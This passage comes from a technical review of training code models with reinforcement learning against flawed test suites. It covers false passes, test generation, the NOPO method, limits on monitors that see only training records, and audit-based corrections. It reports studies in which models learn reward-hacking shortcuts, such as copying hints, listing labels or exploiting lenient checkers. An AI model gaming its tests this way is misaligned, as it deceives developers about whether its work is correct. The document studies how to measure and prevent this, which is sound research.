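| Egashira and colleagues | near misses or a trigger word | 1.7–32 billion | 250–500 | plateau or collapse |
| Helff and colleagues | listing the labels | 7 billion | 500 | plateau |
| Khalifa and colleagues | changing the target or test | up to 8 billion | a few hundred | fell in some models |

In the last three experiments, one habit could earn reward on every task, whereas in Zhang's each task had its own bugs. The theory of shared parameters predicts different results in these two cases, because rewarding a habit on one task raises the reward on others only if the habit also works there. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from 58 studies that the kind of error matters more than its rate.

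*Arctic-SWE* is the main evidence against this explanation, since its false passes were varied and the model still scored lower. The rule for retiring tasks may explain the lower score. A direct test would be to train the same model on two suites with equal false-pass rates, one that accepts scattered bugs and one that accepts a single general shortcut.

The best evidence that the shortcut's initial frequency matters comes from the experiment with fixed amounts of fine-tuning data, because only the share of cheating examples varied. The arithmetic runs are consistent with this, since a word that the model never wrote did no harm. But frequency alone can't explain the results. False passes made up about 15% of rewarded programs from the start of Zhang's runs and did not spread, while a set of examples with only 1.2% cheating was enough to start the cheating in *Countdown-Code*. However, each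 individual bug in Zhang's experiment was much rarer than 15%, and most were useful only on their own task.

Model size does not explain the pattern either. Models with 1.7, 7 and 32 billion parameters all collapsed with "python", and the half-billion-parameter model that learned to copy hints also lost nearly all its accuracy. In *Countdown-Code*, the models that cheated most after fine-tuning on the 1.2% mixture had 7 or 8 billion parameters, but one 3-billion-parameter model learned to cheat without any examples. Helff and colleagues found the opposite trend within the GPT-5 family, where the smallest model used the shortcut on 368 of 1,000 tasks and the largest on four.

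**Training length.** Longer training gives a model more time to find a shortcut, as the label-listing run suggests. But the number of steps is a poor measure of training length because step sizes differ between experiments. Zhang's counts imply 16 programs per step, while the arithmetic experiment used 256 answers per step, so an 800-step run of Zhang's used about 12,800 programs. The arithmetic models had written about that many answers when the checker was accepting nearly all their near misses. False passes can spread within that much training, but they did not in Zhang's runs.

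The size of the gain from training also limits how much harm an experiment can show. On the arithmetic task, Qwen could gain 65 points, and the "Certainly" error removed about a third of that. In Zhang's experiment, training with either suite added only about two points on new tasks. Losing a third of that would mean a loss of about 0.7 points, just below the upper bound of 0.75. Zhang's result therefore rules out a large absolute loss in that setting, but not the loss of a substantial share of what training could have added.

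## How much does adding tests help?

The first few tests usually catch most of the wrong programs. Later tests mainly catch rarer errors, and each one adds a small risk of rejecting correct programs.

### Smaller passing sets

A valid test is one that every correct program passes. Adding one to a one-sided suite can shrink the set of passing programs but never grow it, because programs must still pass all the old tests. Correct programs pass the new test too, so the larger suite remains one-sided.

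Adding a test lowers a fixed policy's pass rate by the probability that the policy writes a wrong program that passes the old tests but fails the new one. The policy's correctness, the probability that it writes a correct program, stays the same, so the pass rate becomes a tighter upper bound on it. In the median example, a fourth test that expects 2 for [9, 1, 2] would reject both the mean program and the lookup program. The pass rate would fall from 0.75 to 0.50, which equals the policy's correctness.

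Under exact reweighting, correctness levels off at c / p, where c is the base policy's correctness and p is its pass rate. A valid test can only lower p, so this plateau can't fall. With c = 0.2 and p = 0.3, for example, a test that catches half of the false passes lowers p to 0.25 and raises the plateau from 0.67 to 0.80. Correctness also can't fall at any fixed β, because it equals

c × exp(β) / (1 + p × (exp(β) − 1)),

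which grows as p shrinks. All this assumes that the base policy sometimes writes a correct program. If it never does, correctness stays at zero under any valid suite, and a test that catches every false pass leaves nothing to reward.

### No guarantee for gradient training

Better tests can make reward too rare for gradient training. Suppose a policy writes a correct program with probability 0.01 and a wrong program that passes the tests with probability 0.09. About 57% of groups of eight then contain a passing program, and GRPO can learn from them. Perfect tests would reduce that share to 8%. Only wrong programs passed in the lost groups, but some of them may have been useful steps toward a correct one.

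A new test can also change the relative probabilities of the programs that still pass. Suppose one shared parameter controls the length of a model's programs. The model writes a short wrong program with probability 0.2, a medium-length correct program with probability 0.4, and a long wrong program with probability 0.4. All three pass the existing tests, so training changes nothing and the probability of a correct program stays at 0.40.

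A new test then rejects the long program. Exact reweighting would raise correctness to 0.67, but gradient ascent can only adjust length, so it makes programs shorter and eventually favors the short false pass over the medium-length correct program. Once training has multiplied the odds of short against medium and of medium against long by ten, the pass rate is 0.98 but correctness is only 0.16, so adding a valid test has made the trained model worse.

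### How many random tests are enough?

A program that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − ε)^n. It therefore takes 299 tests to have at least a 95% chance of rejecting a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs. The share of passing programs that are wrong on less than 1% of inputs also depends on how many bad programs the model writes, so it need not be 95%.

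The calculation applies to one program chosen without looking at the test results. A developer who searches a million candidates for one that passes will find false passes even if each is unlikely. If all million are wrong on 1% of inputs, about 50,000 of them would pass 299 tests on average.

In such a search, the chance that at least one bad candidate passes all n tests is at most the sum of the candidates' individual chances (the union bound), or 1,000,000 × 0.99^n. Keeping this bound below 5% takes about 1,700 tests. Searching ten times as many candidates takes only about 230 more.

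This is the standard bound in learning theory for a hypothesis that fits all its data, with programs as hypotheses and tests as labeled examples. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, give a version for a search that tries programs in order of length and returns the first one that fits. If some correct program has L characters from an alphabet of size A, then with probability at least 1 − δ the returned program's error rate is at most

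(L × ln A + ln(2L² / δ)) / n.

For L = 100, A = 128 and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing an error rate below 1% takes about 50,000 tests.

That guarantee covers the worst case, and a good search may need far fewer tests. Singhal and colleagues had a language model propose programs for tasks such as recognizing prime numbers, and it often found the exact rule from 200 examples. They used held-out examples to choose among the proposals but not to guide later ones.

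### When the searcher learns about the tests

The union bound requires a list of candidates that does not depend on the tests. A searcher who knows the tests can write a lookup program that stores their answers, and a list made in advance is unlikely to contain it. The bound based on program length does not help either, because a lookup program for n tests must store n answers. That takes at least n characters, and at that length the bound allows an error rate above 100%.

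Test results can leak information even if the tests stay secret. The simple bound still holds if a developer learns only whether each program passed and stops at the first pass. Before any given attempt, every earlier result was a failure, so the results can't affect which program the developer tries next. But if the search continues after a pass, 100 pass/fail results can produce 2^100 different histories, each leading to a different next program. Covering them all with the union bound takes about 7,200 tests. Feedback about which test failed leaks even more information.

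Reinforcement learning uses the same tests many times, and so do research groups that build on each other's benchmark results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) studies such reuse for held-out data in general. One of its guarantees depends on how briefly everything the analyst learned from the data can be described. Developers can also use new tests for the final check. Wang and colleagues released the programs that generate the CodeContests+ tests, and changing a random seed produces new ones.

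### Diminishing returns

Random tests quickly remove programs that often fail, leaving those with rare errors. In this example, half of a policy's programs are correct, 45% are wrong on 30% of inputs, and 5% are wrong on 0.1% of inputs. For each group of wrong programs, the table shows false passes as a share of all the policy's programs.

| Random tests | False passes with common errors | False passes with rare errors | Precision |
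|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 5.0% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 15% | 5.0% | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.04% | 4.9% | 0.91 |
| 100 | about 0 | 4.5% | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 1.8% | 0.96 |

The first 20 tests raise precision by 41 percentage points, and the next 980 raise it by about 5. Whether the remaining errors matter depends on how people use the program. After 100 tests, a passing program gives a wrong answer on fewer than one in 10,000 random inputs, but an attacker could choose those inputs.

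*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on 270 recent contest problems. Random inputs caught 77.8% of wrong human submissions with 20 tests per problem and 81.1% with 50. They argue that the catch rate levels off below 100% because tests overlap in what they detect. If ρ is the average correlation between tests, n tests catch about as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent tests, and that number never exceeds 1 / ρ. If ρ = 0.1 and each test catches a wrong program 20% of the time, the catch rate levels off at about 89%.

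However, a curve can flatten without having such a limit. The tests in the table are independent, and 3,000 of them would raise precision to 0.995. The catch rate has such a limit only if the test generator never produces inputs that expose certain errors.

### Tests aimed at likely mistakes

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an error that random inputs practically never expose. The task is to add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks each path separately, which is fast on random trees because they are shallow. On a chain of 100,000 nodes, it takes about 5 billion steps and runs out of time, but a random generator is extremely unlikely to produce a chain.

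The HardTestGen method combines several kinds of test input. A language model writes small inputs, then writes programs that generate larger random ones. It also describes plausible but flawed solutions and writes generators for inputs that would break them. The researchers measured the effect on programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, averaging over four levels of difficulty. Precision rose from 42.4% with the small inputs alone to 64.7% with the random ones added and 79.2% with the targeted ones as well. The share of correct programs that passed fell from 92.3% to 92.0% and then 91.7%.

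*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent to write tests that break specific wrong programs. The agent reads a wrong submission that passed the existing tests, tries small inputs to find its weakness, and then generates a larger input that makes it fail. On 1,000 problems with custom checkers, these tests raised the share of wrong programs rejected from 84.0% to 96.1%, while the share of correct programs accepted fell only from 96.6% to 96.4%. But the programs the agent attacked came from the same collection of submissions as the programs used for scoring, so the tests may catch fewer of a new model's mistakes.

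### The cost of an invalid test

Suppose each added test has a 0.1% chance of being invalid, independently of the others. The probability that all the tests are valid is then 90% for 100 tests and 37% for 1,000. A single test with a wrong expected answer can reject every correct program, in which case any program that passes is a false pass, however good the other tests are.

The risk of adding an invalid test can outweigh the gain in precision. In the example with common and rare errors, suppose that any invalid test makes the whole suite useless. Multiplying the precision by the chance that every test is valid gives 0.89 for 20 tests, 0.83 for 100 and 0.35 for 1,000. The product is highest at about 16 tests. This assumption is pessimistic, because many invalid tests reject only some correct programs, or none.

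Real rates of invalid tests may be higher than 0.1%. Shi and colleagues found that 0.34% of the inputs in CodeContests+ broke the rules of their problems, although all had passed the original validity checks. Experts inspected 600 of CodeHacker's tests and found them all valid. By the same arithmetic as before, this rules out an invalid rate above about 0.5% with 95% confidence. At that rate, 100 independent tests would all be valid only 61% of the time.

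Invalid inputs can also make a suite look stronger than it is. When Shi and colleagues removed them from CodeContests+, the share of wrong programs rejected fell from 82.2% to 82.1%, because some of those programs had failed only on invalid inputs.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that altering existing inputs to make more tests, then filtering out poorly tested problems, cut the estimated false-positive rate in the original CodeContests from 62% to 4%. But the altered inputs also caused many of the wrongful rejections described earlier.

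### Both error rates on contest suites

In *CodeContests-O*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often test suites accept wrong programs and how often they reject correct ones, using about 11 million contest submissions. The three versions of CodeContests+ run the same test generators one, three or five times.

| Suite | Average tests per problem | Wrong programs rejected | Correct programs accepted |
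|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 96 | 81.5% | 85.2% |
| CodeContests+ (1x) | 25 | 86.0% | 85.7% |
| CodeContests+ (3x) | 62 | 88.8% | 85.1% |
| CodeContests+ (5x) | 97 | 89.4% | 83.8% |
| CodeContests-O | 40 | 90.9% | 89.4% |

Going from 62 to 97 tests caught another 0.5% of the wrong programs but rejected another 1.2% of the correct ones. CodeContests-O did better on both measures with fewer tests. Its builders ran draft tests on known correct and incorrect programs, then had a language model revise the generators whose tests had misjudged programs. Because this process replaces tests as well as adding them, it can reduce both errors. As with CodeHacker, the builders used submissions from the same pool to improve the tests and to score them.

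The share of correct programs accepted also depends on how researchers run the tests. Cai and colleagues found that HardTests, the collection made with HardTestGen, accepted 68.1% of correct programs. Shi and colleagues measured 98.3% on ordinary problems and 86.6% on problems with custom checkers. They had first removed invalid inputs, repaired the checkers and copied the contest site's compiler settings. These changes probably explain much of the difference.

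Lower error rates did not always produce a better model. The smallest version of CodeContests+ beat CodeContests on both measures, but when Cai and colleagues trained a model on each, the one trained on CodeContests+ scored slightly lower on LiveCodeBench (26.5% against 27.1%). Chance could explain so small a gap.

### Checking the tests before training

Developers can catch many invalid tests by running them on a program they already trust. Rajan had an AI model write tests to reject wrong programs known to pass the existing tests on repository tasks, and the reference fix failed 65 of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result. Some of the tests imported code from the wrong place, and one required the opposite of the documented behavior. In another study, He et al. compare the outputs of up to eight human solutions, which also guards against a mistake in any one of them.

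A test that accepts the reference fix may not reject any wrong patches. In Rajan's experiment, an AI judge often said that a new test would reject a particular wrong patch. Running the code settled 61 of these claims, and only 31 were right.

Developers can also test the checker by fuzzing it, which means feeding it many awkward inputs to expose faults. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated wrong answers to small math, coding and tool-use tasks and ran them through checkers with planted bugs. One code checker, which gave credit for printing the expected text, accepted 55% of the wrong programs. Requiring the function to return the right value reduced this to 26%, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero, though only for the errors Ray generated. Ray trained no language models, so the study doesn't show how much harm the bugs would do in real training.

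Fuzzing with only wrong answers can make a checker that rejects everything look perfect. One tool, jsonschema, rejected all 80 of Ray's faulty tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them. The set contained no correct calls, whose rejection would have revealed the problem.

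## Can training rely on rejections and check only the accepted programs?

Training on rejections alone can still teach a model to write false passes, which are wrong programs that the tests accept, because making rejected programs less likely makes the others more likely. Auditing passing programs can show which ones are wrong. Developers never need to audit a rejected program, because one-sided tests reject only wrong programs.

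### How Negative-Only Policy Optimization works

Xu and colleagues designed Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) for checks whose rejections are reliable but whose passes are not. Like GRPO, it samples a group of programs for each task and runs the tests. It then lowers the probability of the rejected programs, without directly raising the probability of the passing ones. For each rejected program, the update has three steps:

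1. Compute Δ, the logarithm of the program's current probability minus the logarithm of its probability under the base policy.
2. Push the program's log probability down with strength 2 / (1 + exp(−bΔ)), where b is a setting. This is the slope of the loss (2/b) × ln(1 + exp(bΔ)).
3. Multiply the push by the share of the group that passed.

The push has strength 1 at the start of training and weakens as the program becomes rarer. With b = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the push halves once the program is about 60,000 times less likely than under the base policy. For a program of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), this happens when the average probability of each token drops by only 2%.

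The third step exists because a rejection shows the model what to avoid but not what to write instead. If all 16 programs in a group fail, the weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If four pass, each of the 12 rejected programs gets a weight of 0.25, for a total of 3. If 12 pass, each of the four rejected programs gets 0.75, again for a total of 3. The total is largest, at 4, when half the group passes.

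### Higher pass@16, but not higher correctness

Xu and colleagues mainly report pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 answers is correct. Across five collections of code, logic and math problems, Qwen3-4B averaged 46.9% before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. Qwen3-8B averaged 44.9%, 48.3% and 52.1%.

The researchers trained and scored the models on the same problems, although training used only the partial checks. The gain also appeared on new problems. After training on CodeContests, the 4B model's average pass@16 on three other code collections was 29.5% with NOPO and 23.3% with GRPO, compared with 23.7% before training.

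Pass@k for large k is a different goal from correctness, which is pass@1. The table shows the 4B model's results on CodeContests.

| Attempts (k) | Base policy | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

GRPO raised correctness by 12 percentage points and NOPO by only two. On LiveCodeBench, NOPO's pass@1 was slightly below the base policy's.

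Pass@16 can rise without a change in correctness if a model spreads its successes over more problems. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and never solves another. Its correctness over the two problems is 25%, and its pass@16 is about 50%. If it instead solved each problem a quarter of the time, its correctness would still be 25%, but its pass@16 would be 99%.

Pass@16 also counts a problem as solved if one program is correct and the other 15 are false passes. This helps a developer only if they can find the correct program, which the tests can't distinguish from the false passes. The share of passing programs that were wrong fell from 20.7% to 16.6% under NOPO but rose under GRPO. A developer who samples many programs and ships one that passes may therefore prefer the NOPO model, while one who makes a single attempt would do better with GRPO. But correctness also rose under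 GRPO, so there was no Goodhart drop in this experiment for NOPO to prevent.

### Why rewarding passes and penalizing rejections are equivalent on average

Suppose one developer gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection, and another gives 0 for a pass and −1 for a rejection. The second reward is always 1 lower than the first, so their averages are J_test and J_test − 1, which have the same gradient. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general rule that subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled action.

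In the earlier three-program example, the policy writes a correct program with probability 0.2, a false pass with probability 0.3 and a rejected program with probability 0.5. Raising the log probability of a sampled program raises that program's logit by 1 minus its probability and lowers every other program's logit by that other program's own probability. A penalty reverses both changes. The table averages these changes over the programs the policy might sample.

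| Logit | Rewarding passes | Penalizing rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| False pass | 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 |
| Rejected program | −0.2 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.25 | −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 |

The second method never rewards the false pass, but the false pass gains as much as it does under the first. Each penalty raises the other programs' logits in proportion to their probabilities, so the false pass's logit rises more than the correct program's because the model already writes the false pass more often.

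In the example, NOPO's loss and group weight multiply all three average changes by the same factor, so they change the speed of training but not its path. With exact gradients, correctness still rises at first and then falls. Training favors some passing programs over others, even though Xu and colleagues describe them as unlabeled.

The equivalence holds only for programs sampled from the current policy. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) notes that it can fail when updates use data from an earlier policy without correcting for the difference. Xu and colleagues made several updates from each batch of programs, so they met the sampling condition only approximately.

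### What explains the gain?

Since the expected gradients are equal, NOPO's advantage must come from its loss, its group weights, other differences in the training setup, or learning from finite samples. Xu and colleagues separated some of these possible causes by training the 4B model on TACO.

| Method | Pass@16 on TACO | Average on three other collections |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 15.9% | not reported |
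| Plain penalties for rejections | 18.4% | 38.7% |
| NOPO's loss without group weights | 17.8% | 38.5% |
| NOPO | 19.5% | 41.4% |

The new loss did not help by itself, and adding the group weights raised pass@16 by 1.7 points on TACO and 2.9 elsewhere. But plain penalties already account for 2.5 of NOPO's 3.6-point lead over GRPO, and they have the same expected gradient as plain rewards for passes. GRPO differs from both because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, and in these runs it also had a small KL penalty. The ablation doesn't include a method that rewards passes with the same task weights and no KL penalty, so it doesn't show how much penalizing failures matters.

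At the start of training, the group weights multiply a task's expected gradient by roughly its pass rate, so a task with a pass rate of 0.8 gets eight times the weight of one with 0.1. This makes the improvement in pass@16 somewhat surprising, because Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Let Gains FADE* that pass@100 was highest when training focused on fairly hard tasks, with pass rates of 0.25 to 0.4. The group weights may instead help by removing noisy updates from groups in which every program failed.

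Such gains can occur without false passes. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model with a reward based on whether its answers were correct. Penalties alone gave a pass@1 of 75.7% and a pass@256 of 96.9%, compared with 76.3% and 95.5% for GRPO. Rewards alone gave 74.1% and 91.2%. On code, NOPO's lead over GRPO was smaller where false passes were more common. It led by 5 to 7 points on CodeContests, where about a fifth of passing programs were wrong, and by 3 to 4 points on TACO, where about two thirds were. If NOPO worked mainly by avoiding rewards for false passes, its lead should have been larger on TACO.

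Finite samples are a more plausible explanation. When training rewards sampled programs, chance can decide which passing program dominates. A penalty instead raises the probability of all the unsampled programs together. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed in small problems that baselines with the same expected gradient, and even the same variance, can lead to different final policies. Low baselines, which resemble rewarding passes, made policies commit early to whatever they had tried. In a two-action problem with a low baseline and natural gradients, 5% to 22% of runs settled on the worse action, depending on the step size.

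Decugis and colleagues found that emphasizing failures during training spreads probability over tokens that the model never samples, especially with Adam, a common optimizer that rescales each update. This can help a model that has become too narrow, but too much of it blocks learning. Xu and colleagues saw signs of the same problem, and for methods based mainly on penalties they kept the last model saved before its outputs became too random.

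### What test results cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues ask whether any method could find or remove false passes using only the training record. This record includes every task, program and test result, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients. Its only information about correctness comes from the test results, and the tests can accept wrong programs but never reject correct ones.

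Proposition 4.1 concerns detecting whether any false passes exist. Two training runs can have the same starting model, tests and random choices, even though every passing program is correct in one run and some are false passes in the other. Both runs sample the same first program, get the same test result and make the same update, so they also sample the same second program, and so on, which keeps their records identical at every step. A monitor that reads only the record must therefore give the same answer in both runs, and is wrong in one of them. If the monitor is randomized, its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

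Knowing that some passing programs are wrong is not enough to identify them (Proposition 4.2). Swapping the labels in any labeling of the passing programs as correct or wrong gives another labeling that also fits the record. So for any passing program, a monitor's answer is wrong at least half the time under one of the two labelings.

Proposition 4.3 applies the same argument to controllers, which add a correction to each training update. Moya and colleagues want a controller that always lowers the false-pass rate without lowering correctness. If an update did this under one labeling, it would lower correctness under the swapped one. So no controller that uses only the record can guarantee success under both labelings. The result covers KL penalties and NOPO, which uses only test results and the model's own probabilities.

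All three results are about the worst case, so they rule out a guarantee that holds for every labeling consistent with the tests, but a method may still work on a particular task. For example, the three tests for the median function would fit equally well with a task that asks for the mean, so test results alone can't show whether the sorting program or the mean program is the false pass. A reviewer or language model that understands the specification can tell, because the task says "median", but the propositions exclude that knowledge. They also exclude what an audit would reveal.

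### Correcting the update with audits

Developers can use audits to estimate the gradient of the false-pass rate, F, and subtract a multiple of it from each update. But the same model parameters affect how often the model writes correct programs and how often it writes wrong ones that pass, so this correction on its own can reduce both.

Moya and colleagues' projected audit correction first removes the part of the correction that would change the pass rate. If g is the gradient of the pass rate and h the gradient of F, the correction moves the parameters against

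h − (g · h / |g|²) × g.

Since J_test = J_true + F, a correction that lowers F without changing the pass rate, J_test, must raise correctness, J_true, by the same amount.

Suppose a model has two parameters, with g = (1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0.3). The gradient of correctness is g − h = (0.4, −0.3). The table shows the rates of change under each correction.

| Correction | Pass rate | False-pass rate | Correctness |
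|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: (−0.6, −0.3) | −0.60 | −0.45 | −0.15 |
| Projected: (0, −0.3) | 0 | −0.09 | +0.09 |

The ordinary update still raises the false-pass rate, here by 0.6. The projected correction must therefore be at least 6.7 times as strong as in the table to lower that rate overall.

By Theorem 5.1, a strong enough correction lowers F and raises correctness if the tests are one-sided, the gradients are exact, and accurate audits cover every false pass the policy might write. To limit the share of false passes over a whole training run, the correction must also stay strong enough as the policy changes. Partial audits can be enough if the false passes they find point the correction in roughly the right direction. If developers audit each passing program with probability ρ, weighting each false pass they find by 1/ρ makes the estimate of h correct on average, though noisier when ρ is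 small.

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on the digit-replacement task, where ordinary GRPO had left Qwen2-0.5B correct only 2.2% of the time. With the projected correction and audits of every accepted answer, the model was correct 97.2% of the time. Auditing only about a quarter of accepted answers reduced the average number of audits per run from 293 to 72, out of 320 sampled answers, and the model was still correct 95.2% of the time.

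The projection was not essential to the final result, since the raw correction reached 98.4% with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter as much. But the projected version learned faster, with 85.0% correct after five rounds compared with 65.6% for the raw version. The result for partial auditing matters more in practice, because full auditing reveals the true reward of every sampled answer, and developers could train on those rewards directly. It resembles the finding that using a perfect checker on only some training steps can prevent a collapse. In this experiment, however, a simple rule supplied perfect labels automatically, while audits of code take a lot of work and can be wrong.

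### Estimating correctness from audits of passes

Audits can also measure correctness without changing the training. Correctness is the pass rate times precision, so developers need audits only to estimate precision.

Suppose a policy's pass rate is 0.80, and an audit of 200 randomly chosen passing programs finds 170 correct. Precision is then about 0.85, and correctness is about 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. The 95% Wilson interval for precision is 0.79 to 0.89, so the interval for correctness is roughly 0.64 to 0.71. This treats the pass rate as known exactly, which is reasonable if developers have tested many thousands of programs.

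Rejected programs need no audit because their true reward is certainly 0. If the auditors instead chose from all programs, ignoring the test results, they would need about 530 audits for an equally precise estimate. The reduction is larger at lower pass rates. At a pass rate of 0.10, auditing only passing programs takes about one sixtieth as many audits as choosing from all programs, for the same precision.

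The sample must come from the policy that developers want to measure, since precision can change during training. Each task's share of the sample should also match its share of all passing programs. Auditing one program per task would give too much weight to tasks that the model rarely passes, where precision is often lower.

Even if all 200 audited programs were correct, up to about 1.5% of passing programs could still be wrong, and false passes that are rare at first can become more common later in training.

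### When the tests reject correct programs

Wrongful rejections undermine both methods. NOPO acts directly only on rejected programs, so a wrongful rejection trains the model against a correct answer. In the SWE-Gym group for the pandas warning, NOPO would train the model against all six rejected patches, although at least four of them failed only because of their wording. Plain rewards for passes would do the same damage on average, because the two methods have equal expected gradients. But NOPO also loses its main justification, that rejections are trustworthy.

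An invalid test that rejects every correct program is worse still. NOPO then gives a group a weight above zero only when it contains a false pass, so it would push down correct programs only in those groups.

When audits are used to estimate the share of correct programs, the formula becomes pass rate × precision + W, where W is the probability of writing a correct program that fails the tests. In the example, a fifth of programs fail. If 30% of those are correct, W is 0.06 and the share of correct programs is 0.74, which is outside the interval of 0.64 to 0.71 calculated from passing programs alone. Auditing more passing programs would only narrow the interval around the wrong value, so developers would have to audit rejected programs too. If 15 of 50 randomly chosen rejected programs turned out to be correct, the combined estimate would be 0.74, with an interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.79.

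The audit correction also misses correct programs that the tests reject, as Moya and colleagues acknowledge. If the pass rate rises by 0.02 during training and the false-pass rate falls by 0.01, the share of programs that are correct and pass rises by 0.03. But if the model also stops writing correct programs that the tests reject, and these had made up 0.05 of its output, the total share of correct programs falls by 0.02, even though audits of passing programs would show only the improvement.
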